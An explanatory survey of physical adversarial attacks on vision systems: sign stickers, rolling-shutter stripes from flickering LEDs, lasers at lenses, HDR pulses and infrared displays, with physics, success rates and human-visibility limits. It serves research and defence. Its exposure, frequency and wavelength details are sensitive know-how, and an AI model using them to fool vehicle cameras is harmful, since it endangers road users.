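# Defending cameras against physical adversarial attacks, and why invisible light is hard to detect

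## What is a physical attack on a camera's perception?

A physical adversarial attack alters the scene in front of a camera, the scene's lighting or the light reaching the lens, so that a computer vision system misreads what the camera records. It does not change the stored image file. Physical attacks are studied as a kind of adversarial example, an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Early work on adversarial examples changed the pixel values of digital pictures. In their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write the altered picture as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is a change within a fixed bound. The attacker looks for the δ that moves the model's output furthest from its output on x.

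Someone at the roadside can alter a road sign, the light that falls on it or the glass in front of a parked car's camera, but has no direct access to the image's pixels. Much of the research therefore uses road vehicles as its test case. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) rates the capability needed to attack a vehicle's camera as low, since a printed pattern can be enough. It rates the capability needed to attack laser rangefinders (lidar) as medium, and radar as higher still.

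### From light to decision

Gupta and Passerone divide a vehicle's vision system into sensing, data processing, inference and output. Information about a traffic sign has to pass through all four stages before it affects the driving, and an attack can enter at several points.

Light from the sun or a lamp strikes the sign, and a small part of what the sign reflects enters the lens, which focuses it onto the sensor. Many cameras have an infrared-cut filter, which keeps most near-infrared light from the sensor. Near infrared lies just beyond the red end of human vision, at wavelengths of roughly 780 to 1,000 nanometres, but silicon sensors can detect it. A camera without the filter therefore records light that a person beside it cannot see. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* that one published infrared laser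 attack works only on cameras that lack the filter.

The sensor then turns light into numbers. A global shutter makes all pixels collect light at the same time, while a rolling shutter, which is cheaper and very common, starts each row of pixels slightly later than the row above. The exposure time is how long a row collects light for one frame, and the row readout time is the delay between the start of one row and the start of the next. Guo, Wu and colleagues worked with the main camera in the reference design of Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. The camera has 1,088 rows and a row readout time of 30 microseconds, so the bottom row starts about 33 milliseconds after the top one. With an exposure time of one millisecond, only about 33 neighbouring rows collect light at any moment.

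The top and bottom of one picture therefore show slightly different moments. This makes no difference for a parked car, but if a lamp changes brightness during those 33 milliseconds, some rows come out brighter than others and the picture has horizontal stripes. A long exposure would blur the stripes together, but it would also blur everything that moves. Guo and colleagues say driving cameras usually need an exposure shorter than 1/500 of a second.

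An image processor then converts the raw values into an ordinary colour picture by filling in missing colours, setting the white balance and brightness, and reducing noise. None of these steps separates an attacker's light from other light.

In the system that Guo, Wu and colleagues studied, the image then passes through two models. A detector locates the sign and draws a box around it, software crops the picture to that box, and a classifier assigns the crop to a class such as "stop" or "speed limit 30". Either model can fail while the other works correctly. In the same experiments, the striped light hardly affected the accuracy of the detector's boxes, and the errors arose in the classifier. Other systems use a single network to both locate and classify signs.

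The camera also captures the sign many times as the car approaches. Tracking software links the detections from frame to frame. The system then selects one reading, by a vote or some other rule, and passes a list of objects to the software that plans the driving. Apollo's traffic-light recognition, for example, uses a window of 1.5 seconds.

### The stickers on the stop sign

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers form an adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one region, that causes a model to err. They needed no special light and were in plain view. The researchers shaped them to look like graffiti, reasoning that people are used to seeing vandalised signs and would ignore them.

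The team had trained the target classifier on 17 common American signs, and it was 91% accurate on its test set. The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier's top prediction was "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame of the video. The stickers caused the intended error in 84.8% of those frames. A different layout, with stickers that spelled out words, caused the intended error in only two thirds of the stationary photographs.

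These figures are for a classifier alone. The team cropped each picture by hand, so no detector had to find the sign first. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the rate at which the classifier made the attackers' chosen error fell to about 70%. In the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu and colleagues, 2017) disputed that the result carried over to detectors. But Eykholt and colleagues soon reported a modified attack that worked against YOLO, a widely used detector.

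### On the object, on its illumination, or at the lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts physical attacks into changes to the scene, light injected while the camera is recording, and changes to the camera's own optics. The second group includes both light that falls on a sign and light beamed straight into the lens. Defenders have reason to separate these two because they reach the sensor by different routes, so this report sorts attacks by where they act.

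Stickers and posters change how the object looks. They stay in place and affect any passing vehicle whose model is susceptible, and a road inspector can find and remove them.

Other physical attacks leave the object untouched and change its illumination. These light-based attacks use emitted or reflected light in place of a printed pattern, and they leave no trace on the object once the light is gone. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) lit objects with rapidly modulated LEDs that looked to people like ordinary lighting, and obtained the error they had chosen in up to 84% of cases. They describe these as the first physical adversarial examples that human eyes cannot see. Light-based attacks can also be visible. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier labeled it 80 km/h.

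An attacker can target the lens by directing a laser into the camera or tampering with the glass. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted, translucent sticker on the lens that alters the picture without changing the objects in view. He and colleagues studied small scratches on the lens or its cover, which have little effect until a bright, compact light shines through them and produces a streak across the image. On a public set of driving scenes, the streaks made software that estimates distance from a single camera place target vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Such damage affects only the car that carries it, so, as He and colleagues point out, the defender has to inspect the optics because searching the scene won't help.

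Some cases are hard to classify. Gupta and Passerone mention retroreflective patches that look harmless by day but cause errors at night, when they reflect the car's own headlights. The patch is on the object, but the reflected light causes the errors. Other deceptions, such as a screen showing a picture of a pedestrian, don't exploit any peculiarity of a model. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes objects designed to fool the perception system from ordinary objects placed to mislead it.

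### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's inputs and outputs, and often designs the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. Guo, Qian and colleagues add a grey-box case for partial knowledge. White-box tests assume more knowledge than most real attackers would have, but Eykholt and colleagues deliberately chose one, arguing that a defender should plan for the strongest opponent. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 physical attacks on visual perception, eight of which are white-box.

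An attacker may know about more than the model. The effect of a light-based attack also depends on the camera's shutter and exposure, so a defender might benefit from keeping those settings secret or varying them. Knowledge of the defence matters most. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive, and a defence can more easily pass tests against attackers who are unaware of it than tests against adaptive attacks.

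An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. On the same pictures, the untargeted success rate is always at least as high as the targeted rate. In randomly cropped pictures, the stop-sign stickers caused some error in about 90% of cases and the chosen error in about 70%. Attacks on detectors usually aim to hide a real sign or make the detector report one that isn't there.

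### How to count successes and alarms

The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which an attack produces the intended error. A defence that raises an alarm needs two further numbers. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose that a test of some alarm gave these invented counts:

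| | Frames | Sign misclassified | Flagged as attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked frames | 200 | 150 | 180 |
| Clean frames | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The attack success rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The true positive rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

All three need care because the classifier in this example gets one clean frame in ten wrong. Eykholt and colleagues allow for this by counting a view only if the classifier gets the matching clean picture right. If the classifier got the clean pictures wrong for 20 of the 200 attacked views, and got those 20 wrong under attack too, the corrected rate would be 130 out of 180, or 72%.

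At 30 frames a second, a false positive rate of 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds of ordinary driving. Hardly any drive includes an attack, so nearly all alarms would be false. The alarm also missed 20 attacked frames, and the table does not show in how many of them the sign was misclassified. The share of attacked frames that get past the alarm and also cause an error could therefore be anything from zero to 10%.

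### A frame is not a drive

Measuring an attack's success rate per frame causes the largest distortion. A driver or a planning program acts on the system's settled reading of a sign, and the per-frame rate can be a poor guide to that reading. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 and found that three of them memorise a sign after detecting it. The researchers showed a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. These three cars still held the reading a minute later, and cleared it only after driving past where the sign had stood.

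This kind of memory changes what an attack has to achieve. If an attack fails in every frame during the first half of a car's approach and succeeds in every frame during the second half, its success rate per frame is 50%. An attack meant to hide a real sign would fail, because the car stored the sign during the first half, but one meant to make a false sign appear would succeed, because detection during the second half is enough.

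Wang and colleagues express this as a formula. They divide the car's approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and assume the attack succeeds in each with probability x. Hiding a sign then succeeds with probability x^m, and making a false one appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. For x = 0.5 and m = 5, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%. In measured data, a version of the sticker method that hides stop signs from a detector succeeded in 56.8% of frames. Using the same reasoning, they estimated that it would succeed in only 6.6% of approaches.

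The formula assumes that the stretches are independent, but on real drives they may not be. An attack that worked throughout every sunny approach and never on a cloudy one could also score 50% per frame, yet it would succeed on half of all drives rather than 3%. The 6.6% estimate is therefore rough, though tests on the cars themselves are consistent with it. Of 30 combinations of printed attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both involved stop signs and the same car. These tests covered only attacks that hide signs, in daylight and at 5 miles an hour.

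An attack that makes a camera misclassify a sign is more dangerous when the wrong class stays the same from frame to frame, because a system that checks whether its readings agree could notice errors that vary. In outdoor tests by Guo, Wu and colleagues, the version of their attack without a chosen target caused errors in 81.5% of frames on average, but only about half of the frames showed the same wrong class.

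A defence can act at four places along this route. The first is the optics and the sensor, where a filter or a different kind of shutter can keep the disturbance out of the recording. The second is the image, which software can examine or repair before the model receives it. The third is the model, which can be trained to resist attacks or designed to limit how much any one region of the image can affect the answer. The fourth is the whole system, which can compare a reading with later frames, other sensors and a map.

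## How does flickering light put stripes in a picture?

Stripes from flickering light are a common problem in photography. Lamps on mains electricity brighten and dim with the alternating current, and many LEDs are dimmed by switching them on and off very quickly. Both flicker above the flicker fusion threshold, the frequency beyond which people see a flickering light as steady. A rolling shutter with a short exposure records the flicker as dark bands across the picture. *BurstDeflicker* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected examples of these bands from 369 places, including offices, supermarkets, subway stations and car parks. *RIFLE* (2025) deals with similar stripes in phone pictures of OLED screens and LED displays.

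These bands are accidental and usually only spoil a photograph. An attacker uses the same effect but chooses the flicker so that the bands change a model's output.

### From the lamp to the pixel

Sayles and colleagues worked out how a flickering lamp changes each pixel. Their derivation rests on one fact about sensors, that a pixel adds up all the light it receives while its row is open. At any moment, the light that a pixel receives from a point in the scene is proportional to

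R × (A + B × s)

Here R is the share of light the surface reflects at that point, A is the strength of the ambient light, and B is the strength of the attacker's lamp at full power. The lamp's setting, s, runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). If nothing moves, only s changes while the camera takes the picture.

Suppose that each row stays open for an exposure time t. The pixel adds up the light over that time, and the sensor multiplies the total by a fixed gain, G. The ambient light is constant, so it contributes G × R × A × t. The lamp contributes G × R × B times the sum of s over the exposure, and that sum equals t times the average of s. Writing g(y) for the average of s while row y was open gives

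pixel value = (G × R × A × t) + (G × R × B × t) × g(y)

or, in words,

pixel value = ambient image + lamp image × g(y)

The ambient image is the picture that the camera would take with the attacker's lamp off. The lamp image is the picture it would take with the lamp steadily at full power and no other light. Neither has any stripes. They come entirely from g(y), which in full is

g(y) = (1/t) × ∫ s(u) du, with u running from the moment row y opens to the moment it closes.

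The stripes run straight across the picture because g is the same at every position within a row. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs has a separate g for each colour, which makes the stripes coloured. If the lamp is steady, g is the same for every row and the picture just looks brighter. With a global shutter, g is also the same for every row, however fast the lamp flickers.

Under the formula, the attacker's lamp can only add light, so every pixel stays between its value in the ambient image and the sum of the two images. This makes the stripes translucent, and the object remains visible through them. A lamp that lights the whole object evenly can also make only bands, not the arbitrary patterns that can be printed on a sticker.

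Ambient light also makes the stripes fainter. Qu and colleagues use an equivalent formula for mains lighting, in which the contrast depends on the ratio of steady to flickering light. For example, a lamp might swing between off and twice its average brightness, with an exposure short enough to capture both extremes. If the steady light is as strong as the lamp's average, the rows range from 50% to 150% of their average brightness, but if it is nine times as strong, they range only from 90% to 110%.

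### What a longer exposure does

Sayles and colleagues took their pictures with a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone, whose row readout time is about 10 microseconds. The pictures had 3,024 rows, so the last row started collecting light about 30 milliseconds after the first. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, or 500 microseconds, about 50 rows collect light at once. Neighbouring rows share 98% of their exposure, while rows 50 apart share none.

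Even if the lamp switches on abruptly, the picture has no sharp edge, because the brightness climbs over about 50 rows. With an exposure of 1/750 of a second it climbs over 133 rows, and with 1/250 it climbs over 400, more than an eighth of the picture.

A flicker that repeats can disappear altogether. Suppose that the lamp's brightness follows a sine wave with frequency f. Its average over an exposure t, taken row by row, is again a sine wave, but the swing between bright and dark shrinks by the factor

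|sin(πft) / (πft)|

The product ft is the number of flicker cycles that fit into one exposure. For a flicker of 1,000 hertz (cycles per second) on this phone, the arithmetic gives:

| Exposure time | Rows open at once | Cycles per exposure | Share of the swing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 s | 50 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1/750 s | 133 | 1.33 | 0.21 |
| 1/250 s | 400 | 4 | 0 |

At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, some rows collect light during the bright half of a cycle and others during the dark half. At 1/250, every row collects light over four whole cycles and receives the same total, so the stripes vanish. Changing the exposure changes the stripes' contrast but not their spacing, which stays at 100 rows. Some contrast remains if the exposure doesn't cover a whole number of cycles, but at 1/250 of a second, a sine wave of 1,000 hertz or more keeps at most 8% of its swing.

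A longer exposure removes fine stripes first, because it weakens fast flicker more than slow flicker. With 100-hertz flicker and an exposure of 1/250 of a second, about three quarters of the swing in brightness remains. But each cycle covers 1,000 rows, so the whole picture has room for only three broad bands.

This matches experience with ordinary flicker. *VDFP* (2026), on removing flicker from video, notes that a shorter exposure typically makes the banding worse. Qu and colleagues took their banded pictures with exposures of 1/1000 to 1/2000 of a second. For clean pictures of the same scenes, they used 1/50 or 1/60 of a second, depending on the local mains frequency, so that each row was exposed for a whole number of flicker cycles. They had to photograph static scenes because movement can't be repeated exactly for the second picture.

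### A coffee mug that becomes perfume

Sayles and colleagues gave their pictures of LED-lit objects to ResNet-101, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In one case, they tried to make the classifier label a coffee mug "perfume". In comparison pictures without the attack, it recognised the objects every time, with an average confidence of 68%.

At exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen answer in about 94% of pictures. The rate fell at longer exposures, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. The researchers attribute the failure to overlap between the rows' exposures, which makes a rolling shutter with a long exposure behave more like a global one.

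The researchers then photographed the mug from different angles and distances. With an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, 84% of 167 pictures were classified as "perfume", and with 1/750 of a second, 72% of 194 were. A similar test with another object had a rate of 79%. The height of the pattern varied from picture to picture because the lamp and camera were not synchronized. The researchers had designed the signal to tolerate this.

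Even so, the researchers could not produce just any error. In simulations with five objects, they first looked for wrong answers that the classifier could easily be pushed towards, then aimed for those. Across the three most promising wrong answers for each object, the success rate ranged from 35% for getting a rifle labelled as binoculars to 99% for getting a mug labelled as perfume. The simulated attack also weakened when the object filled about a tenth of the picture or less.

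Bright surroundings reduced the effect, as the formula predicts. Sayles and colleagues therefore expected the attack to be used in dim places or under controlled indoor lighting, for example against a home security camera. Their experiments date from 2020 and used a single classifier, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The dependence on exposure and ambient light carries over to other systems because it comes from the camera, not the model.

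### Light aimed at the lens

In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) pointed a flickering laser at the camera itself. This light reaches the sensor without reflecting off the object, so the lamp's term no longer includes the reflectance R. The bands appear over whatever the camera sees, so an attacker does not need to light up a particular object.

A single pulse of light affects every row that is open at any time during the pulse. The number of affected rows is roughly the exposure time plus the length of the pulse, divided by the row readout time, so even a very short pulse makes a band at least as wide as the set of rows open at once. Köhler and colleagues tested this formula on a webcam and a surveillance camera, and the measured bands closely matched it.

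In daylight that number can be small. The surveillance camera had a row readout time of about 18.5 microseconds, and its exposure was about 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one. By the same rule, the narrowest bands would be about two rows high in sunshine and 11 under cloud. In dim light the camera needs a far longer exposure, which makes fine bands impossible.

Within the daylight range, however, more objects disappeared at longer exposures, because the sensor collected more of the laser's light at 200 microseconds than at 32 and the bands were still narrow. Sayles and colleagues found the opposite trend at exposures of 500 microseconds and above. A defender cannot assume that a slightly longer exposure will help against light aimed at the lens.

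Köhler and colleagues produced bands on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, from cheap home cameras to an iPhone 7, but not on an eighth camera, which had a global shutter. To measure the effect on object detection, they recorded the bands in near darkness and laid them over frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, making about 7 million altered frames.

They counted an object as hidden if the detector had found it in the clean frame but no longer drew a box that sufficiently overlapped the original one. Their main result is that the attack hid up to 75% of objects from SSD, a detector designed for speed. The paper's detailed results vary with the settings and reach 90% for SSD and 65% for Faster R-CNN, a slower and more accurate detector. They simulated the attack by pasting in bands from real cameras, so the results don't capture how a camera under attack might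 adjust its exposure or focus.

The same study compared the bands with blinding the camera. The researchers measured how much each frame differed from the one before, and set the alarm threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms on normal video. Even with the settings that worked worst for the banding attack, one standard measure of image similarity caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the banded frames. The bands alter less of the picture than glare does, although they badly disrupt the detector.

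### Stripes on a road sign

Attacking a camera on a moving car is also harder because the sign grows and moves within the picture as the car approaches, so the stripes cross it in different places. The classifier may then give different wrong answers in different frames. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier method of Sayles and colleagues on a real road in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*. It caused errors in 54.5% of frames on average, but the most common wrong class appeared in only 22.4%.

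GhostStripe was built to keep the error stable. LEDs near the sign shine on it, and the system adjusts their flicker to the position of the approaching car. The 2025 GhostStripe paper extends the 2024 conference paper and adds a software defence called GhostBuster.

The main road tests used a stop sign and a car moving at about 10 km/h, in partly cloudy daytime weather, with an exposure of 1/1000 of a second. The whole sign was in the camera's view from 32 metres away down to 10 metres. Without an attack, the classifier classified every test picture correctly.

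GhostStripe has an untargeted version and a targeted one, which was meant to turn the stop sign into a "priority road" sign. Both require the camera's specifications and the car's position at every moment. The targeted version also needs a device fitted to the victim's car, so someone must first get physical access to it.

| | Untargeted version | Targeted version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the victim's car | None | A device fitted to the car |
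| Best run: frames with the same wrong class | Over 94% | Over 97% |
| Average success, white-box | 81.5% (any error) | 83.2% (chosen error) |
| Average success, black-box | 73.4% (any error) | 82.4% (chosen error) |

The 94% in the paper's abstract is the share of frames in the best run that were assigned the same wrong class. In an average run, the share was about half. The attackers could not choose which wrong class appeared. The targeted version was much more consistent, but it required access to the car.

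In the black-box tests, the researchers designed the light signal using only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, and the targeted version did almost as well as it had with full knowledge of the classifier. Both versions did worse when the researchers gave the attacked pictures to a classifier they had not used in designing the signal, and the targeted version got worse by more.

### Where the road attack weakens

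Distance weakens the stripes because less of the lamp's light reaches the camera and the sign covers fewer rows. When the whole sign first came into view, the targeted version of the attack caused some error in 77.6% of frames and the error the attacker chose in only 46.7%. Within 25 metres, these shares rose above 97% and 80%. The higher success rate at close range is a problem for the car because a later reading may override an earlier one.

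A sign 75 centimetres high would cover about 300 rows of this camera's picture at 10 metres, but only about 94 at 32 metres. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, about 33 rows are open at once, which leaves room for several distinct stripes even on the distant sign. At 1/250, 133 rows are open at once, so any change in the lamp spreads over more rows than the distant sign covers.

Guo and colleagues tested different exposure times on a one-tenth-scale model road. At 1/750 of a second or shorter, the targeted attack worked at every distance. At 1/500 it worked well only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres. At 1/250 it never produced the chosen error, though some other errors remained at short range. Sayles and colleagues had found much the same limit with a phone, although the phone's rows open three times as fast. Both cameras take about 30 milliseconds to scan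 a picture, so an exposure of 1/250 of a second blurs a similar fraction of it.

Bright light also weakened the attack in the laboratory. The researchers warn that direct sunlight on a sign, usually over 100,000 lux, may overwhelm the lamp, but ordinary daylight under partial cloud did not do so in their road tests. In dimmer conditions, a sign with reflective sheeting was about as vulnerable as a matt one, but in brighter light the attack on the reflective sign faded more quickly with distance. Varying the car's speed between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference.

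The attack worked better on some signs than on others. With the camera standing still 16 metres away, the untargeted version caused errors in 89.8% of frames for a stop sign in the white-box test, but in 54.8% for a yield sign. In the black-box test, it caused no errors for the yield sign. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the sign's upside-down triangle is too unlike the other signs' shapes, and stripes cannot change a sign's outline.

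Attacking the detector that locates the sign was harder than attacking the classifier. It required a shorter exposure and a shorter distance, and the researchers tried it only in simulation. They did not test what a car would do after misreading the sign, and they knew of no publicly available driving software that reads traffic signs as it drives. Only one of the two cameras they used was made for vehicles.

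### Cameras that merge several exposures

The newest work on pulsed light targets high dynamic range (HDR) imaging and does not depend on rows. Many cameras now use HDR, taking several pictures with different exposure times and merging them into one. This preserves detail in both bright and dark areas, but it relies on the light staying the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulses that fell unequally on the separate exposures, so the camera merged pictures that did not match.

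The formula for g still applies to each exposure, but the harmful difference here is between exposures, not between the rows of one picture. The effect varies with the software that merges the exposures, and added light can even make the final picture darker. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames became extremely dark compared with pictures under a continuous light. On a battery-powered Wyze home camera, 33.7% did. The Wyze camera's low-visibility response came on in all ten trials with the pulses, and in none of ten with steady light or with flashes at random frequencies.

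Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the display stopped showing a planned path. They do not claim to know which part of the software caused this. In their simulations, the effect was strongest at short range and in dim surroundings.

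## Why do people fail to notice these attacks?

Some attacks put stripes on a stop sign that are easy to see in a car's recordings, but someone standing beside the sign sees only a sign with a light on it. Researchers call these attacks invisible, but they use the same word for digital attacks that are hidden in a quite different way.

### Two meanings of "invisible"

A digital attack is invisible if people who look at the altered picture cannot tell that it has changed. *SSTA* (2023) reports a test in which more than 20 people looked at pictures on a screen, with the clean original on the left and altered or unaltered copies beside it. They had 100 seconds for each picture and could zoom in freely. They judged pictures altered by the new attack to be unchanged about 89% of the time.

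A light attack is invisible in another sense. Its effect is plain in the picture but absent from the scene as people see it.

A common limit on δ, the change to the picture in a digital attack, lets each pixel change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Suppose instead that part of a sign has a pixel value of 100 in ordinary light, and that a flickering lamp adds anything from 0 to 100, depending on the row. The values now run from 100 to 200, far outside the limit. A person at the roadside sees no stripes, only a sign that looks steadily brighter, as if the lamp had added 50 everywhere. (The example ignores the corrections that a camera makes to brightness.)

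Sayles and colleagues set no limit on pixel change when they designed their light signals, because they regarded the light as invisible "by design". Only the capabilities of the lamp and the camera constrained them. A pixel limit describes how hard an attack is to notice for someone comparing two pictures, but a passer-by sees neither picture.

Testing a defence only against small pixel changes does not show whether it can handle stripes of this size. However, anyone can see the evidence in a recording of a light attack, while even a patient examiner may miss a digital change.

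### How the eye averages flicker

Above the flicker fusion threshold, a flickering light looks as bright as a steady light with the same average intensity (the Talbot-Plateau law). *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (Davis, Hsieh and Lee, 2015) gives the usual range for the threshold as 50 to 90 hertz. In its test, ten people viewed a patch of light whose whole area flickered in unison, and they stopped detecting the flicker near 65 hertz. One cycle at that frequency lasts about 15 milliseconds, 30 times as long as an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. A row of pixels exposed that briefly can therefore record a bright or dark moment that the eye blends with the moments before and after it.

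The threshold varies from person to person. *How Long Depends on How Fast* reports values from 30.6 to 81.9 hertz, with a mean of 49.4, for people looking at a strong light that filled their field of view. The threshold also depends on what people look at. In *Recognizing Words and Reading Sentences with Microsecond Flash Displays*, eight people looked at words made of extremely short flashes and stopped seeing flicker at only 16 to 23 hertz. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* lists brightness, size, colour, ambient light and position on the retina among the other influences.

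Some claims that an attack is invisible assume too low a flicker threshold. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) describes an earlier attack that projected two alternating images onto a face, and states that people cannot see the change above 25 hertz. That is below every individual threshold in *How Long Depends on How Fast*, so a bright projection at just over 25 hertz would probably flicker visibly.

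Rolling-shutter attacks on signs do not have this problem. The vehicle camera that Guo and colleagues used takes about 9 milliseconds to scan a sign 300 rows high. A lamp has to flicker faster than about 110 hertz to fit even one complete cycle of light and dark onto that sign, which is already above the usual fusion range.

### When eye movements reveal the flicker

People can still see flicker above the fusion threshold when their eyes move. During a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes from one point to another, the image of a small lamp sweeps across the retina. A flickering lamp leaves a row of separate images, called a phantom array, instead of the smooth streak left by a steady lamp. The eye's movement turns changes over time into differences in position, much as a rolling shutter does.

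The brain reduces visual sensitivity during a saccade, but *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* notes that people can still see the phantom array, particularly at night. Car LED tail lights are a familiar source. In *Flicker can be perceived during saccades*, Roberts and Wilkins (2013) tested 11 people in an almost dark room and found that, on average, they could tell flicker from steady light up to 1,980 hertz. In *Visibility of temporal light artefact from flicker at 11 kHz*, Brown, Foulsham and colleagues (2020) used a very narrow, bright light and found a few observers who could still detect the pattern at 11,000 hertz.

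*Visibility and annoyance of the phantom array effect varies with age* (Miller, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed figures. Its 55 participants sat in a dim room, three metres from a small LED against black cloth, and moved their eyes from side to side in time with a metronome. The table gives the share of views in which they reported a phantom array when the LED's brightness followed a sine wave.

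| Flicker frequency | Lamp swings between off and twice its average | Lamp swings 25% above and below its average |
|---|---|---|
| 120 Hz | 81% | 18% |
| 400 Hz | 91% | 34% |
| 800 Hz | 88% | 35% |
| 1,200 Hz | 85% | 38% |
| 2,400 Hz | 81% | 22% |
| 4,800 Hz | 48% | 16% |
| 10,000 Hz | 14% | Not tested |

People also reported a pattern in 13% of views of a steady light, so on average they did not detect the flicker at 10,000 hertz. Much of the decline occurs because the LED's images get closer together as the frequency rises. The participants' eyes reached about 500 degrees a second, so the images were 0.1 degrees apart at 4,800 hertz and 0.05 degrees apart at 10,000. The LED was 0.06 degrees wide, so its images overlapped at 10,000 hertz and merged into a streak.

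The right-hand column is closer to an attack in daylight. Sunlight on a sign does not flicker, so it reduces the relative change in brightness for both the eye and the camera.

Conditions in this experiment made detection easier. Miller and colleagues had shown the participants what a phantom array looks like, and 25 of the 55 had a history of migraine, which made them more sensitive on average. Kong, Perz and Heynderickx ran a similar test in a normally lit room for *An experimental investigation on developing a visibility measure for the phantom array* (2025). Ten of 36 volunteers new to the effect could not reliably identify it in the practice trials, even after an explanation. Those who went on to the main test were most sensitive at around 600 to 1,000 hertz.

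All these people looked directly at a lamp, whereas a driver looks at a sign lit by one. The closest match is an experiment in *The visibility of the phantom array effect under office lighting condition* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2019), in which twenty people in their twenties moved their eyes across a narrow paper strip on a table under a flickering office lamp. When the strip was white and the table black, they could detect 600-hertz flicker once the light swung about 14% above and below its average. When the strip was black and the table white, they picked out the flickering light in only about 70% of trials, even at the maximum swing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

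Some road signs have pale symbols on a dark colour and others have dark symbols on white, so flicker may be much easier to see on some signs than on others. Sharp edges generally make flicker easier to see. Davis and colleagues also showed their ten observers a pattern that was bright on one side and dark on the other, rapidly alternating with its reverse. All ten saw flicker above 200 hertz, and the median observer stopped seeing it only above 500 hertz. A lamp on a sign is a weaker stimulus because it brightens the whole surface at once and never swaps the light and dark parts.

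Flicker in the range that produces stripes is therefore not strictly invisible. A person who glances quickly across a dark scene may notice it, especially if the lamp itself is in view. Even then, it would not look like an attack. In the questionnaire by Miller and colleagues, 78% of participants said they saw phantom arrays in everyday life. They mentioned lighting in buildings most, followed by driving.

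### Light beyond the red end of vision

Infrared attacks can go unnoticed without flicker. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) describe a spinning display they built that attaches to a traffic sign. They call its 860-nanometre infrared LEDs invisible because they put the upper limit of human vision at about 760 nanometres.

However, the eye's sensitivity to infrared light fades gradually as the wavelength increases. *Boosting 2-photon vision with adaptive optics* notes that the standard sensitivity curves for the eye's colour receptors continue to 830 nanometres, so a strong enough infrared lamp can look faintly red. The component seller DigiKey warns customers that they may see this glow if they look straight into an 850-nanometre lamp, and says 940-nanometre lamps are about 100 times less visible.

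Whether people can see a near-infrared LED glow depends on the light's wavelength and strength. *High-Fidelity NIR-LED Direct-View Display System for Authentic Night Vision Goggle Simulation Training* reports tests in an almost completely dark room. LEDs at 880 and 900 nanometres needed nearly 60 times as much current as one at 780 nanometres before the glow appeared, and one at 940 nanometres showed no glow at any current it could safely carry.

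Distance also makes the light harder to notice. *Longer wavelengths in sunlight pass through the human body* used a ceiling panel of 3,024 LEDs at 850 nanometres. Even in a darkened room, people could see its light only from close up, and not from the half-metre at which they sat for the experiment. A driver passing a far smaller device several metres away has little chance of noticing it, though an inspector who puts an eye close to the equipment at night might.

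People can also see some infrared light far beyond these wavelengths. *Seeing nonspectral colors with single wavelength stimulation in two-photon vision* reports that pulsed lasers are visible up to 1,200 nanometres. This happens when two infrared photons reach the same light-sensitive molecule almost at once and act like one photon of half the wavelength. It requires very concentrated light, so the finding has little relevance to ordinary LEDs.

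### Extra brightness and equipment

Some attacks light up an object with a flickering lamp, which adds stripes to the camera's picture. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, object that people can see the added light even if they cannot see it flicker.

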